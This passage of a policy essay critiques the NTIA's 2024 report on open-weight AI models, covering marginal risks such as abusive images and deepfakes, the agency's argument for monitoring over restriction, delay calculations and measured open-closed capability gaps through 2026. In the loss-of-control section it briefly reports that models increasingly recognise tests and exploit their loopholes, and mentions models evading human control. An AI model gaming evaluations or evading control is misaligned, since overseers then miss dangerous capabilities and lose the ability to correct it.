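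A comment from OpenAI came closer to isolating the effect of publishing weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had caught hackers with links to foreign governments using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI told the NTIA that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The NTIA reasonably replied that these hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available.

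The report found that the marginal risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite more evidence, much of it from AI companies, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. This evidence does not establish how much open models contribute. Companies can monitor only their own services, so their reports will tend to show misuse of closed models even if attackers use both.

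### Use by rival states

The agency worried that "countries of concern" could adapt American open models for military or intelligence work without paying to train their own. It considered many US open models more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Open weights could also weaken US controls on chip exports and give foreign militaries models that work even where network access is poor.

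The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well. This shows that Chinese developers learned from Meta's releases, but it doesn't show how long they would have needed without them or how much any military gained. The NTIA acknowledged that the marginal effect on military research was unknown and would depend on what each country could do by itself.

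On the other side, the agency expected open American models to strengthen alliances and give the United States more influence over international standards. Developing countries with access to American models might rely less on models from rival states. These benefits were also forecasts. The NTIA supported the claim about alliances by listing economies that encouraged open models, including South Korea, Taiwan and France, but it did not estimate how American releases had changed their policies. It admitted that applications built on American weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values.

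The assumption of a large American lead was soon out of date. By August 2025, the open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss in biology were all Chinese. As foreign open models improve, restricting American ones does less to hold back rival states and gives other countries more reason to adopt the foreign models.

### Abusive images and the size limit

The NTIA was much firmer about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII, sexual images of real people made or shared without their agreement). It concluded that open models increased the marginal risk of both, compared with closed models and with existing technologies.

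Before generative AI, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic, such as anime-style images. Making a realistic fake of a real person took a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software. By 2024, someone could adapt an open image generator with a small set of photographs and produce realistic images in almost unlimited numbers. The agency cited work by Stanford researchers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights online child abuse material, and warned that the volume could overwhelm police and online platforms' moderators. Developers of closed models can at least block requests for such images.

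Safeguards on closed models do not always prevent such abuse. The NTIA acknowledged that the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. Still, the evidence on this harm differed in kind from the evidence on weapons, because people were already suffering from it. The harm remained difficult to measure precisely, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still little systematic data on how common or severe such abuse was.

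However, these images came from models outside the scope of the NTIA's report. The report's main example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 10-billion cut-off, and its training data included known CSAM. According to the agency, no open text-to-image model above the cut-off existed at the time. The agency still wrote that "open foundation models" increased the risk, although its glossary reserves that term for models large enough to count as dual-use foundation models.

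Strictly speaking, the NTIA's best-supported finding of marginal risk does not meet the agency's definition of the term. It fails the other-technology condition because the harm came from small models, and it fails the future-release condition because people had already downloaded the weights. The agency said it was extrapolating from smaller models but did not explain how the finding fit the conditions.

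The agency cited the same fact later, when it listed the disadvantages of restricting weights. It warned that poorly designed rules might fail to address key risks, and gave the example of CSAM and NCII, which come from models "well below the 10 billion parameter threshold".

This is a valid criticism of a rule that applies only above 10 billion parameters. Such a rule would not have covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it would do nothing about the copies already in circulation. But the example supports just as well the conclusion that the government should decide which models to cover by what they can produce or what is in their training data, instead of by their size. The size limit came from the President's order, so the agency could not ignore it in defining the report's scope, but it could still have recommended a separate rule for image generators. It did suggest other responses to abusive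 content, including better moderation by online platforms, and it advised officials to look beyond parameter counts in future.

### Political deepfakes and disinformation

The NTIA seems to have changed its mind about political deepfakes within a page. It first wrote that open models had "introduced marginal risk" to democratic processes, but ended by saying that the large open models of the day might not make the problem substantially worse, because people could already make deepfakes with closed ones.

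Its examples fit the later statement better. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden and discourage them from voting in the primary. In India, campaigners used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. But some accounts after the election suggested that the feared confusion had not occurred, and that the technology had helped politicians reach people in the country's 22 official languages. As with abusive images, most of the open models involved in deepfakes were below the size limit. The verdicts differed mainly because of the baseline, since the agency thought closed models could already do much of the damage in politics.

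For disinformation, the main question was whether the cost of writing false material limits propagandists. If it does, a free model that anyone can run without supervision could greatly increase the supply. Some researchers the NTIA cited expected generative AI to make campaigns cheaper, larger and better tailored to their targets. Others argued that the hard part is getting people to see the material, which a language model does little to solve. The agency did not choose between these views, and it noted that the volume of material alone might still overwhelm the platforms that try to filter it.

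Bengio and colleagues later reported that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing. This strengthens only part of the case for concern. Researchers in such experiments deliver the material to the participants, so the results do not show that a propagandist with an open model would find an audience.

The NTIA treated false information that models produce by mistake similarly. Open models might increase the amount, but some researchers thought that misinformation mainly reaches people who seek it out. The agency also worried that users could remove a model's protections against biased output and then use the model to make decisions about loans or health care. It called for more research into whether open weights substantially changed that risk.

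### Loss of human control

The agency did not apply the test to the third danger in the executive order, that a model could evade human control, because it considered it too early to discuss that danger in depth (endnote 7). It cited an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as evidence that AI agents were still too limited. According to the article, agents had succeeded in the game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real use, and researchers were often still trying to get them to do specific tasks such as booking flights.

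That description of agents is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Bengio and colleagues also found that models were more often recognising when they were being tested and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Missing one would be especially serious for an open model, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

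None of this shows that open weights make loss of control more likely. In its discussion of safety research, the agency gave a reason they might make it less likely, which is that outside researchers need access to weights to study how to keep models under control. But its main reason for postponing the subject was that agents could not do complex work on their own, and by late 2026 that was no longer true.

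### Whether the benefits met the same standard

The NTIA's three conditions apply to benefits too. The agency often listed a benefit's limitations, but it did not consistently ask for evidence that the benefit met the conditions.

On cyber defence, the agency argued that organisations could use open models to detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company, and that a model able to find weaknesses for attackers could also find them for defenders. Its example of a defensive tool, SecurityBERT, is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. The agency admitted this in an endnote, but said that SecurityBERT's abilities "may be indicative" of what larger models can do. It had also extrapolated from small models to large ones when it discussed abusive images. With the SecurityBERT example, it gave no figures comparing the security of organisations using open models and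 those using closed ones. It also observed that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

The evidence that open weights help safety research was more substantial, because researchers had already published work that depended on them. For example, they had used Llama 2 to study how developers train models on human feedback, and other open models to test ways of marking AI-generated text. These studies show that the benefit exists, but its size depends on how much of the work researchers could have done with privileged access to closed models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted in its comment that companies could give safety experts such access.

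The same alternative weakens the case on auditing. The NTIA thought that most useful testing of a model requires access to its weights, and that the most thorough testing requires more. Public weights let anyone do the testing that needs only weights without asking the developer's permission, which is an advantage over letting a company choose its own auditors. But a regulator could require companies to give the weights to independent auditors without publishing them. The agency explained why openness would help outside scrutiny but didn't estimate how much it would add to such a requirement.

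The future-release condition also complicates the research benefits, because researchers could have kept using Llama 2 even if the government had restricted all later models. The marginal benefit is therefore only what they could learn from a newer open model but not from an older one. That could be a lot, since some problems may appear only in more capable models, but the NTIA did not try to separate it from the total benefit.

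The body of the report is more cautious about competition than its summary. In the executive summary, the agency wrote that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". In the chapter on competition, it wrote that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, because few organisations could afford the computing power. It estimated that the chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 were worth about $7 billion. The proposed public computing resource for American researchers would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. The agency expected more competition among companies that build products on models, since a start-up could adapt an open model instead of paying to train one. But it warned that having many products could hide the fact that a few companies still controlled the computing power and expertise behind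 them.

In the executive summary, the agency also presented the benefits as more certain than the harms. It wrote that open models "introduce a wide spectrum of benefits", but that publishing weights "could also engender harms". The report's own findings do not support this difference. The abusive images were at least as real as the research papers, and the expected gains in security and diplomacy were about as speculative as the expected losses.

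## How insufficient evidence became a recommendation not to restrict

The NTIA had found only one clear case of added risk, and it could not tell whether open models overall posed more marginal risks than benefits or vice versa. But the President had asked it for policy recommendations.

### The three options

The *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's report compares three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring models and building the capacity to respond, or accepting openness and perhaps promoting it.

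Restrictions vary widely in severity. The government could ban the publication of certain weights, control their export, license the firms that receive them, require staged release, or limit access even through websites and APIs. The argument for restriction was that it would make dangerous models harder to get, for people who might adapt them to weapons use and for rival states that might build on American work.

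The agency also argued that restrictions would make advanced models less transparent and slow down research, including safety research. Investment and talent might move to more permissive countries, leaving the United States with less control over the technology. Badly drafted rules could miss important risks, and even good ones would achieve little if other countries kept publishing model weights. Some commenters also thought restrictions would violate the constitutional protection of speech. The agency did note that restrictions on narrow classes of models might do less harm than broad ones.

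Under the monitoring option, the government would keep evaluating open and closed models for unacceptable risk and prepare to act on what it found. This would give it time to hire staff and learn while the country kept the benefits of open models. However, monitoring would leave the risks of not restricting them in place. It would also be expensive for the government and burden companies, particularly small ones, and compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets. If the government monitored badly, it could spend the money without reducing the risks much.

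Under the third option, the government could leave everything to industry and researchers, or go as far as favouring open models through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least and might help small businesses and universities, which had fallen behind companies in AI research. But the government would understand less about emerging risks, and promoting open models could make those risks worse. A model that created new biological or cyber threats would be available to everyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

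The agency chose the second option, monitoring, but added part of the third, as it also wanted the government to support openness, possibly through subsidies. A developer with a finished model may publish it under either option. The two options differ in what the government learns and whether it is ready to stop a later model.

### The argument in five premises

The agency did not present its reasoning as a formal argument. The following reconstruction draws on the full report and on NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter that explains the choice:

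1. The government should restrict open weights only if there is enough evidence that their marginal risks outweigh their benefits.
2. The evidence does not settle whether they do.
3. Restricting weights now would cut off some of the evidence needed to settle it.
4. Restrictions are costly, and they do little if other countries publish similar models.
5. Monitoring lets the government restrict weights later if the evidence changes.

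The conclusion is that the government should monitor open models and not restrict them for now. The first two premises are enough to rule out restriction. The other three support waiting as a sensible policy under uncertainty, and they matter most to readers who do not accept the first premise.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

The agency worded the burden of proof in at least three ways:

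- it kept the option of restricting some future models if their risks "sufficiently outweigh the benefits";
- it wanted the government to consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit";
- it wrote that restrictions on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk".

"Sufficiently" sets no particular level, because it only means "enough to justify a restriction", whereas "substantially" requires the harm to exceed the good by a margin. If a model did 100 units of good and 110 of harm, the harm probably wouldn't substantially outweigh the good, so the government would allow the release even though it did more harm than good.

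"Significant evidence" concerns how sure officials are, not how large the harm would be. Suppose a model brings 100 units of benefit but has a 10% chance of causing 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 200, twice the benefit, which most people would call substantial. Yet an official who wanted significant evidence of danger could reasonably say that a 10% chance was not enough. The second and third wordings therefore lead to different decisions in the cases people worry about most, when harm is unlikely but very large.

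The second wording is also oddly broad. Read literally, it applies to every response the agency listed, including better phishing filters and controls on physical materials. Few people would want to wait for proof that a model did substantially more harm than good before improving phishing filters. The agency probably did not intend this, but it never set a lower threshold for milder measures.

The agency expected those who want restrictions to justify them, partly because restrictions would impose substantial burdens on the people who build and use open models. It also described its approach as following "longstanding" US policies in favour of wide access to digital technology. As an example of the government's hands-off tradition, it cited a 1997 Clinton administration framework for electronic commerce, which encouraged industry to regulate itself wherever appropriate.

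That tradition is a reason to release weights by default, though a limited one. A company can usually change or shut down a harmful website, which it cannot do with published weights. The agency also remarked that early supporters of the web expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it could also make them lonely.

At least one commenter, Anthony Barrett, would have put the burden of proof on developers. In a comment NTIA quoted in an endnote, he wanted them to start with staged or structured access and publish the weights only after establishing "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". NTIA cited the comment to illustrate staged release and did not discuss who should bear the burden of proof.

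### How a neutral finding led to a one-sided recommendation

The second premise is mostly sound, because the agency could establish little about most of the dangers. But evidence can be insufficient either because tests found no sign of danger or because nobody ran them, and under the first premise a model stays unrestricted in both cases. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had complained about missing tests, and the agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

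NTIA's main statement of the finding is less balanced than it looks. The agency found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were currently appropriate or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". The opposite of the first claim is that restrictions are inappropriate now, not that they will never be appropriate. Hardly any evidence could show that restrictions would never be appropriate, so the agency conceded very little by saying it lacked such evidence.

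The earlier statement, that the agency could not tell whether risks exceeded benefits or the reverse, is neutral. An official could start from that finding and reach the opposite recommendation by arguing that the evidence does not show that the benefits outweigh the risks, so developers should hold back new weights for now while the government gathers evidence and keeps the option of allowing release later. The two arguments have the same form but differ in the policy that applies while the answer is unknown, which for the NTIA was release.

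The drawbacks of restriction in the fourth premise do little to settle whether to restrict. Most are lost benefits of openness, such as research and transparency, which the agency had already counted when it found that it could not say whether the benefits or the risks were greater. Using them again to justify release counts them twice. A few drawbacks are new, such as talent moving abroad and the difficulty of enforcement. For anyone who does not share the default, the case against restriction has to rest on those, on the weakness of restrictions when other countries publish weights, and on the third and fifth premises.

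The agency also described the scope of its advice inconsistently. In a fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government refrain from restricting weights "for currently available systems". This advice is hard to dispute for weights that are already public. In its press release, NTIA advised against "immediately restricting" the weights of the largest systems, which could include unpublished models. The report's advice clearly covers new releases, since the agency said it supported developers who chose to publish "at this time". But the agency acknowledged that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases, which are the ones a restriction could still affect.

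### What the government learns from a release

The agency's third premise was that prohibiting the release of "some or all" of these weights would limit "crucial evidence-gathering". This is true of some evidence. As NTIA noted, technical tests cannot anticipate all the ways people will use a model once it is public. One of its examples was high school students making fake videos of their classmates. A laboratory could have established that a model could produce such videos, but not how many teenagers would want to make them. Benefits are also hard to predict before release, because many useful applications come from people the developer has never heard of.

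Publishing a model's weights is a much worse way to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon than giving researchers access to it. The agency recommended several ways to gather evidence without public release, including audits of closed models that were ahead of open ones, access to some closed models for independent researchers, and tests of certain open models before release. It also wanted the government to be able to promote limited kinds of openness, such as structured access for researchers, for models that might pose a risk "but for which there is not enough information". By the agency's own account, that was already the situation in July 2024.

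The phrase "some or all" also covers a ban on all new open models, which would stop a lot of research, and a ban on a single model trained on virus data, which would stop very little. The agency had recognised that targeted restrictions might do less harm, but it did not ask whether any of them could be justified even if a general ban was not.

The agency did not spell out a better argument for learning from releases. If each open model is only slightly more capable than the last, its release adds little harm and may give warning of what the next one will do, so a country might learn about a danger while it is still modest. This argument depends on capabilities rising gradually and on someone watching closely enough to notice the warning before the next release.

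### When other countries publish

The fourth premise includes a claim about how well restrictions work. NTIA wrote that if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". But the agency also believed that American open models were well ahead. If they were, a restriction in 2024 could have delayed people who had no equally good foreign model to use.

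The usefulness of such a delay depends on whom it affects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a closed model's answers, or use a foreign release. Defenders with little money, such as volunteers who maintain free software, often have none of these options. A restriction can therefore delay the defenders longer than the adversaries.

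In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance of success. If the rate is λ per year, the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). The group's average gain from an immediate release, measured *t* years later, is that same fraction of the released model's usefulness.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Gain from release, measured after one year |
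|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | very long | nearly 100% |

The first two rates are Commey's baseline assumptions, and nobody has measured them. With these numbers, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they had almost no other way to get the capability. The percentages do not account for how much good or harm each group does with the capability. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and found that each was best under some assumptions. The results depended strongly on the ranges chosen for those assumptions.

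The agency's claim that risks would persist "regardless" was too sweeping, because a restriction might do little against a foreign intelligence service and still hold back amateurs. The claim is stronger when the substitute is a foreign open model rather than stolen weights, which may stay with the thief. Anyone can download an open model, so the restriction would no longer delay amateurs or spies. Strong Chinese open models are now available, which makes this part of the argument more convincing than it was in 2024.

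The agency also drew a more modest conclusion from the same problem, which was that the effectiveness of restrictions depended largely on international agreement. It urged the government to work towards that agreement. This is a reason to seek agreement before imposing a restriction, but it leaves open whether the restriction would be worthwhile once there is agreement.

### Whether the government can still restrict weights later

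The fifth premise faces the most difficult objection. The agency conceded that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed" and that the evidence that would justify a restriction might arise only after developers had released the models concerned. Monitoring therefore preserves the option of restricting later models, but not the one that revealed the danger. If that model is dangerous enough, restricting later ones would come too late to be of much use.

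NTIA's partial answer was that the warning might come from a closed model. If the best closed models show a dangerous capability first, the government could act before open models have it. This works only if the gap is long enough and somebody is testing the closed models. NTIA planned its monitoring around both conditions.

Restriction is easier to reverse than release. If the government delays a model and finds no danger, the developer can publish the same file a year later, but nobody can collect the copies of a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Restrictions can have lasting effects too. Researchers who move abroad may not come back, companies may have built their products on foreign models, and governments do not always end temporary rules when they said they would. For the worst dangers, these losses are much smaller than the harm that releasing the model could cause.

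In July 2024, the government also could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks, so the fifth premise described a capacity it still had to build. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not want export controls on these models yet, but it had suggested that the government prepare them so that officials could impose them when necessary.

### Legal limits

The option to restrict weights later is also less useful if the government lacks the legal power to do so. NTIA suggested that officials might rely on existing laws, such as the Export Administration Act, or that Congress could act, but said it had not considered legal authority in detail.

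The main constitutional question is whether publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment. Some courts have protected open-source software as speech, and several commenters thought the same reasoning could apply to weights. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because both communicate information to a computer. But the agency also cited an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whose title states that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

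The agency did not choose between these positions, but it suggested in an endnote that a restriction based on something other than expression, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges. Courts would still have to decide which restrictions affected expression.

If the courts rejected such restrictions, the government could learn through monitoring that an open model was dangerous but have no power to stop its release. That is a good reason to work out the legal position before an emergency. The Abundance Institute preferred to enforce the law against particular harmful uses after they occur. This suits fraud, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but it is much less help against an engineered epidemic.

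### What a year's delay is worth

To make the disagreement about waiting more precise, suppose a developer has finished a model and the government must choose between allowing its release now and delaying it for a year. The delay would forgo benefits B. With probability p, the model is dangerous and will cause lasting harm H if it becomes public. If it is dangerous, the government discovers this during the year with probability q and blocks the release. Otherwise, the developer releases the model a year late.

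The expected loss from releasing now is pH. The expected loss from delaying is B + (1 − q)pH, because the year costs B and the danger may still go unnoticed. Delay is therefore the better choice if

q × p × H > B.

The table shows how likely the danger must be for delay to break even when B is 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that the year reveals the danger (q) | Break-even p if H is 1,000 | Break-even p if H is 100 |
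|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 2% | 20% |
| 1/10 | 10% | delay never pays |

Even a quite unlikely danger can justify a delay when the possible harm is 100 times the loss from waiting. Hardly anyone would describe a 3% chance as "significant evidence of risk", but it is enough to justify a delay if q is one half and H is 1,000. If H is only 100, the same chance is far too low, and the agency's high standard of evidence seems sensible. Anyone can justify a delay by imagining a large enough H, so the calculation helps only if people can defend their estimates.

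The value of q depends on what the government does during the year of delay. If nobody tests the model, q is close to zero and the delay is a pure loss. The government's lack of capacity in 2024 therefore weakened the case for delay as well as the promise of monitoring. Better testing before release would strengthen both.

Repeating the calculation each year need not lead to a permanent ban. Suppose p is 3% and q is one half. The first year of delay prevents an expected harm of 15 at a cost of 10, so it is worthwhile. If no evidence of danger emerges that year, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.5%. A second year of delay would prevent an expected harm of only about 7.6 at the same cost, so the government should let the developer publish.

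Possible foreign releases make a restriction harder to justify. If there is an even chance (q = 1/2) that someone abroad will soon publish an equivalent model, blocking the American one prevents only half as much harm on average, so the break-even probability doubles from 2% to 4%.

A delay can also help without revealing anything, if defenders use the time to prepare. Commey considers a policy of giving the model to selected defenders before releasing it to the public. The defenders gain a head start only if they finish deploying their protections before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. Suppose deployment takes six months on average, also at a constant rate, and the public release comes after a year. With Commey's baseline rate for adversaries, the defenders would finish in time in about 64% of cases.

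The calculation so far leaves out the agency's third premise, that releasing a model also provides information. That information comes too late to prevent harm from the released model, but it might help the government catch a danger in a later one. In the earlier case, p is 3% and a year's delay prevents an expected harm of 15 but causes a loss of 10. Suppose a later model has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 2,000, an expected harm of 200. If releasing the first model now would raise the chance of catching that later danger in time by 5 percentage points more than a year of private testing would, delay causes an additional expected loss of 10 (5% of 200). The total loss from waiting is then 20, which exceeds the 15 of expected harm it prevents, so immediate release is better.

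If private testing would reveal more about the later model than release would, the adjustment makes delay more attractive instead. The NTIA's argument holds only if release would reveal more than private testing by a wide enough margin. The agency never compared the two, and the pre-release testing it recommended would narrow that margin.

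## Indicators, thresholds and the time available to act

The NTIA's case for waiting depended on the government noticing a danger early enough to respond. The agency therefore proposed an ongoing programme to collect evidence about AI models, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the results called for it.

### What the three steps ask of the government

To start the first step, NTIA wanted the government to standardise testing methods and encourage independent or official audits of certain closed models, or require them "where appropriate and where authority exists". It did not say how many audits the government could compel. Officials would also decide which open models need testing before release and publish as much of the results as possible.

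The government would also keep a portfolio of "risk cases", each describing one way that future open models might cause harm. NTIA wanted the portfolio to include unlikely harms. Each case would need one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. Indicators can be technical, such as how well AI agents can act on the world outside the model, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy the materials for a weapon.

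In the second step, officials compare the indicators with the thresholds. The agency thought this would require engineers, social scientists to study how models affect people and the economy, and lawyers who know privacy, copyright and constitutional law to advise on the consequences of intervening or not intervening. It described building this capacity as a significant part of its recommendation.

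The third step is to act. The government could restrict access to a model or its weights, and require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. But the agency expected that the most effective measures would often not involve weights. For instance, if a model helps people make dangerous objects, the government could restrict the materials.

### Closed models as an early warning

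Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so a monitoring programme that tested only published open models would find each danger too late. The NTIA therefore wanted "leading indicators", measurements that help predict what open models will be able to do. Its main indicator was the performance of the best closed models. Open models had tended to reach the same level "within months or years", so testing today's best closed model gives some idea of what a future open model will be able to do. For this reason, the report recommends auditing closed models.

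The NTIA also suggested tracking how fast open and closed models improve on complex tasks. If open models are improving faster, officials can estimate when they will catch up.

This warning system has gaps. It works for general-purpose models, where closed developers have usually been ahead, but some specialised models have no closed predecessor. Evo, the open model of DNA sequences that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had worried about, is a possible example. An official who watched only the leading chatbots would have had no warning of it. People can also fine-tune an open model on data that no closed developer used, which can give it an ability that auditors never found in closed models. And an auditor who tests a closed model with its safeguards on will underestimate what an equally capable open model can do, because users can remove the open model's safeguards.

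### Why model size is a poor indicator

The executive order had used a much simpler indicator, the number of parameters. The NTIA distrusted it because small models such as Llama 3 8B could already beat much larger ones. Meta released that model after the order came out, so the order's definition was out of date within months.

The amount of computation used in training has a similar problem. The agency accepted it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, but expected better algorithms and processors to make any fixed threshold obsolete. Later data support this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used less than a quarter as much computation to train gpt-oss-120b in 2025 as it had used for GPT-4 in 2023. Yet gpt-oss-120b scores higher on Epoch's general index of capability, at about 141 compared with about 126 for the original GPT-4. Kimi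 K2.5, one of the strongest open models of early 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train by Epoch's estimate, roughly a seventeenth of the 10^26 at which the order had required developers to report to the government.

Powerful models also become small enough to run on ordinary equipment fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less.

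The NTIA listed ten factors for officials to consider instead of relying on one number. Size and computation are still among them, alongside the training data, the range of tasks a model can perform, its measured performance on particular tasks, and how many people use it or are affected by it. The agency said their importance would vary with the situation but did not explain how to combine them. Although a rule based on parameters is crude, a developer can check before training whether it applies, which would be hard with a rule based on ten factors.

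### The policymaking runway

If the government relies on closed models for warning, its time to respond depends on how far behind the open ones are. The NTIA called this time the "policymaking runway", the period between a leading closed model achieving a new capability and an open-weight model achieving the same one. After that, the agency wrote, it may be impossible to remove the capability completely from open models, so restrictions work best before the runway ends.

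The agency did not estimate the runway's length. In endnote 32 it quoted commenters who disagreed widely:

- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap at around 1.5 years, based on benchmark scores.
- Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to clinical trials, estimated 6 to 12 months for open models to match OpenAI's, and longer in specialised fields.
- Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, argued that the gap was shrinking. By its count, an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but Llama 2 had taken only about eight to rival GPT-3.5.
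- Meta thought that no general estimate was possible because too many variables were involved.

Stability AI's first comparison is weak because OpenAI itself published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. Without that comparison, there is little evidence that the gap is shrinking, because Stability AI's other two examples both involve GPT-3.5 and show gaps of eight and ten months.

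Meta had a point, though it also had a commercial reason to discourage a rule based on the gap. The non-profit developer EleutherAI gave a more specific reason for doubt, telling the agency that open models depended mainly on funding, which a handful of rich backers could withdraw at any time. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested asking developers directly about their models' performance and release plans, but noted that they might refuse to answer.

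### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now regularly measure the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI compares the best open model on each day with the history of the best closed models on its capability index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, also at Epoch AI, measures the gap in hacking alone. For each major open model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back from the day the weights came out to the first public closed model that scored as well or better on a different general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

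Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

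| Source | Models or period | Subject | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
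| Mozilla | Published September 2026 | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how strictly the researchers define catching up. Epoch recalculated its scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. When it required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap for early 2026 grew from four months to six.

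The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, its own model, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 97% on a well-known type of mathematics problem, against 100% for GPT-5.5, the best closed model, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate of eight months is probably the better one for V4 Pro.

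It is hard to say whether the gap has shrunk since 2024. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch report that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch later estimated an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The first figure is a range across tasks and the second is an average on a combined index, so the difference does not establish a trend. AISI's figures for hacking are more consistent with each other. AISI estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and a smaller gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and it found in December that the gap had broadly held.

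The danger can grow even when the gap between open and closed models stays the same. Between AISI's two assessments, the hacking ability of the best open models rose considerably because the closed models they trailed had improved. The clearest example of a runway in the NTIA's sense, for a single new capability, comes from Anthropic, which makes closed models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model could also build such exploits.

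These measurements are of little use for biological weapons, the danger that worried many commenters most. AISI says its hacking results do not carry over to other subjects. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss allow a rough estimate. The altered version of that model scored about the same as the closed model o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, and OpenAI released the two models 111 days apart. That suggests there would be under four months to act, but this is a single comparison, and both models came from one company, which could draw on its own closed models when building the open one.

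### How much time is left to make a rule

The runway is the total time available, and the government has to spend some of it on testing and some on making a rule. What remains is

time left = runway − time to evaluate − time to make a rule.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May, so one month is a reasonable allowance for evaluation. The NTIA's inquiry is a useful guide to how long policy work takes: it lasted nine months and produced only advice. The table compares a nine-month process with a rule that officials have drafted in advance and can put into force in one month (an invented figure).

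| Estimate of the runway | Runway in months | Left after a nine-month process | Left with a prepared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Unlearn.AI's upper figure, 2024 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| CAISI, 2026 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | −8 | 0 |

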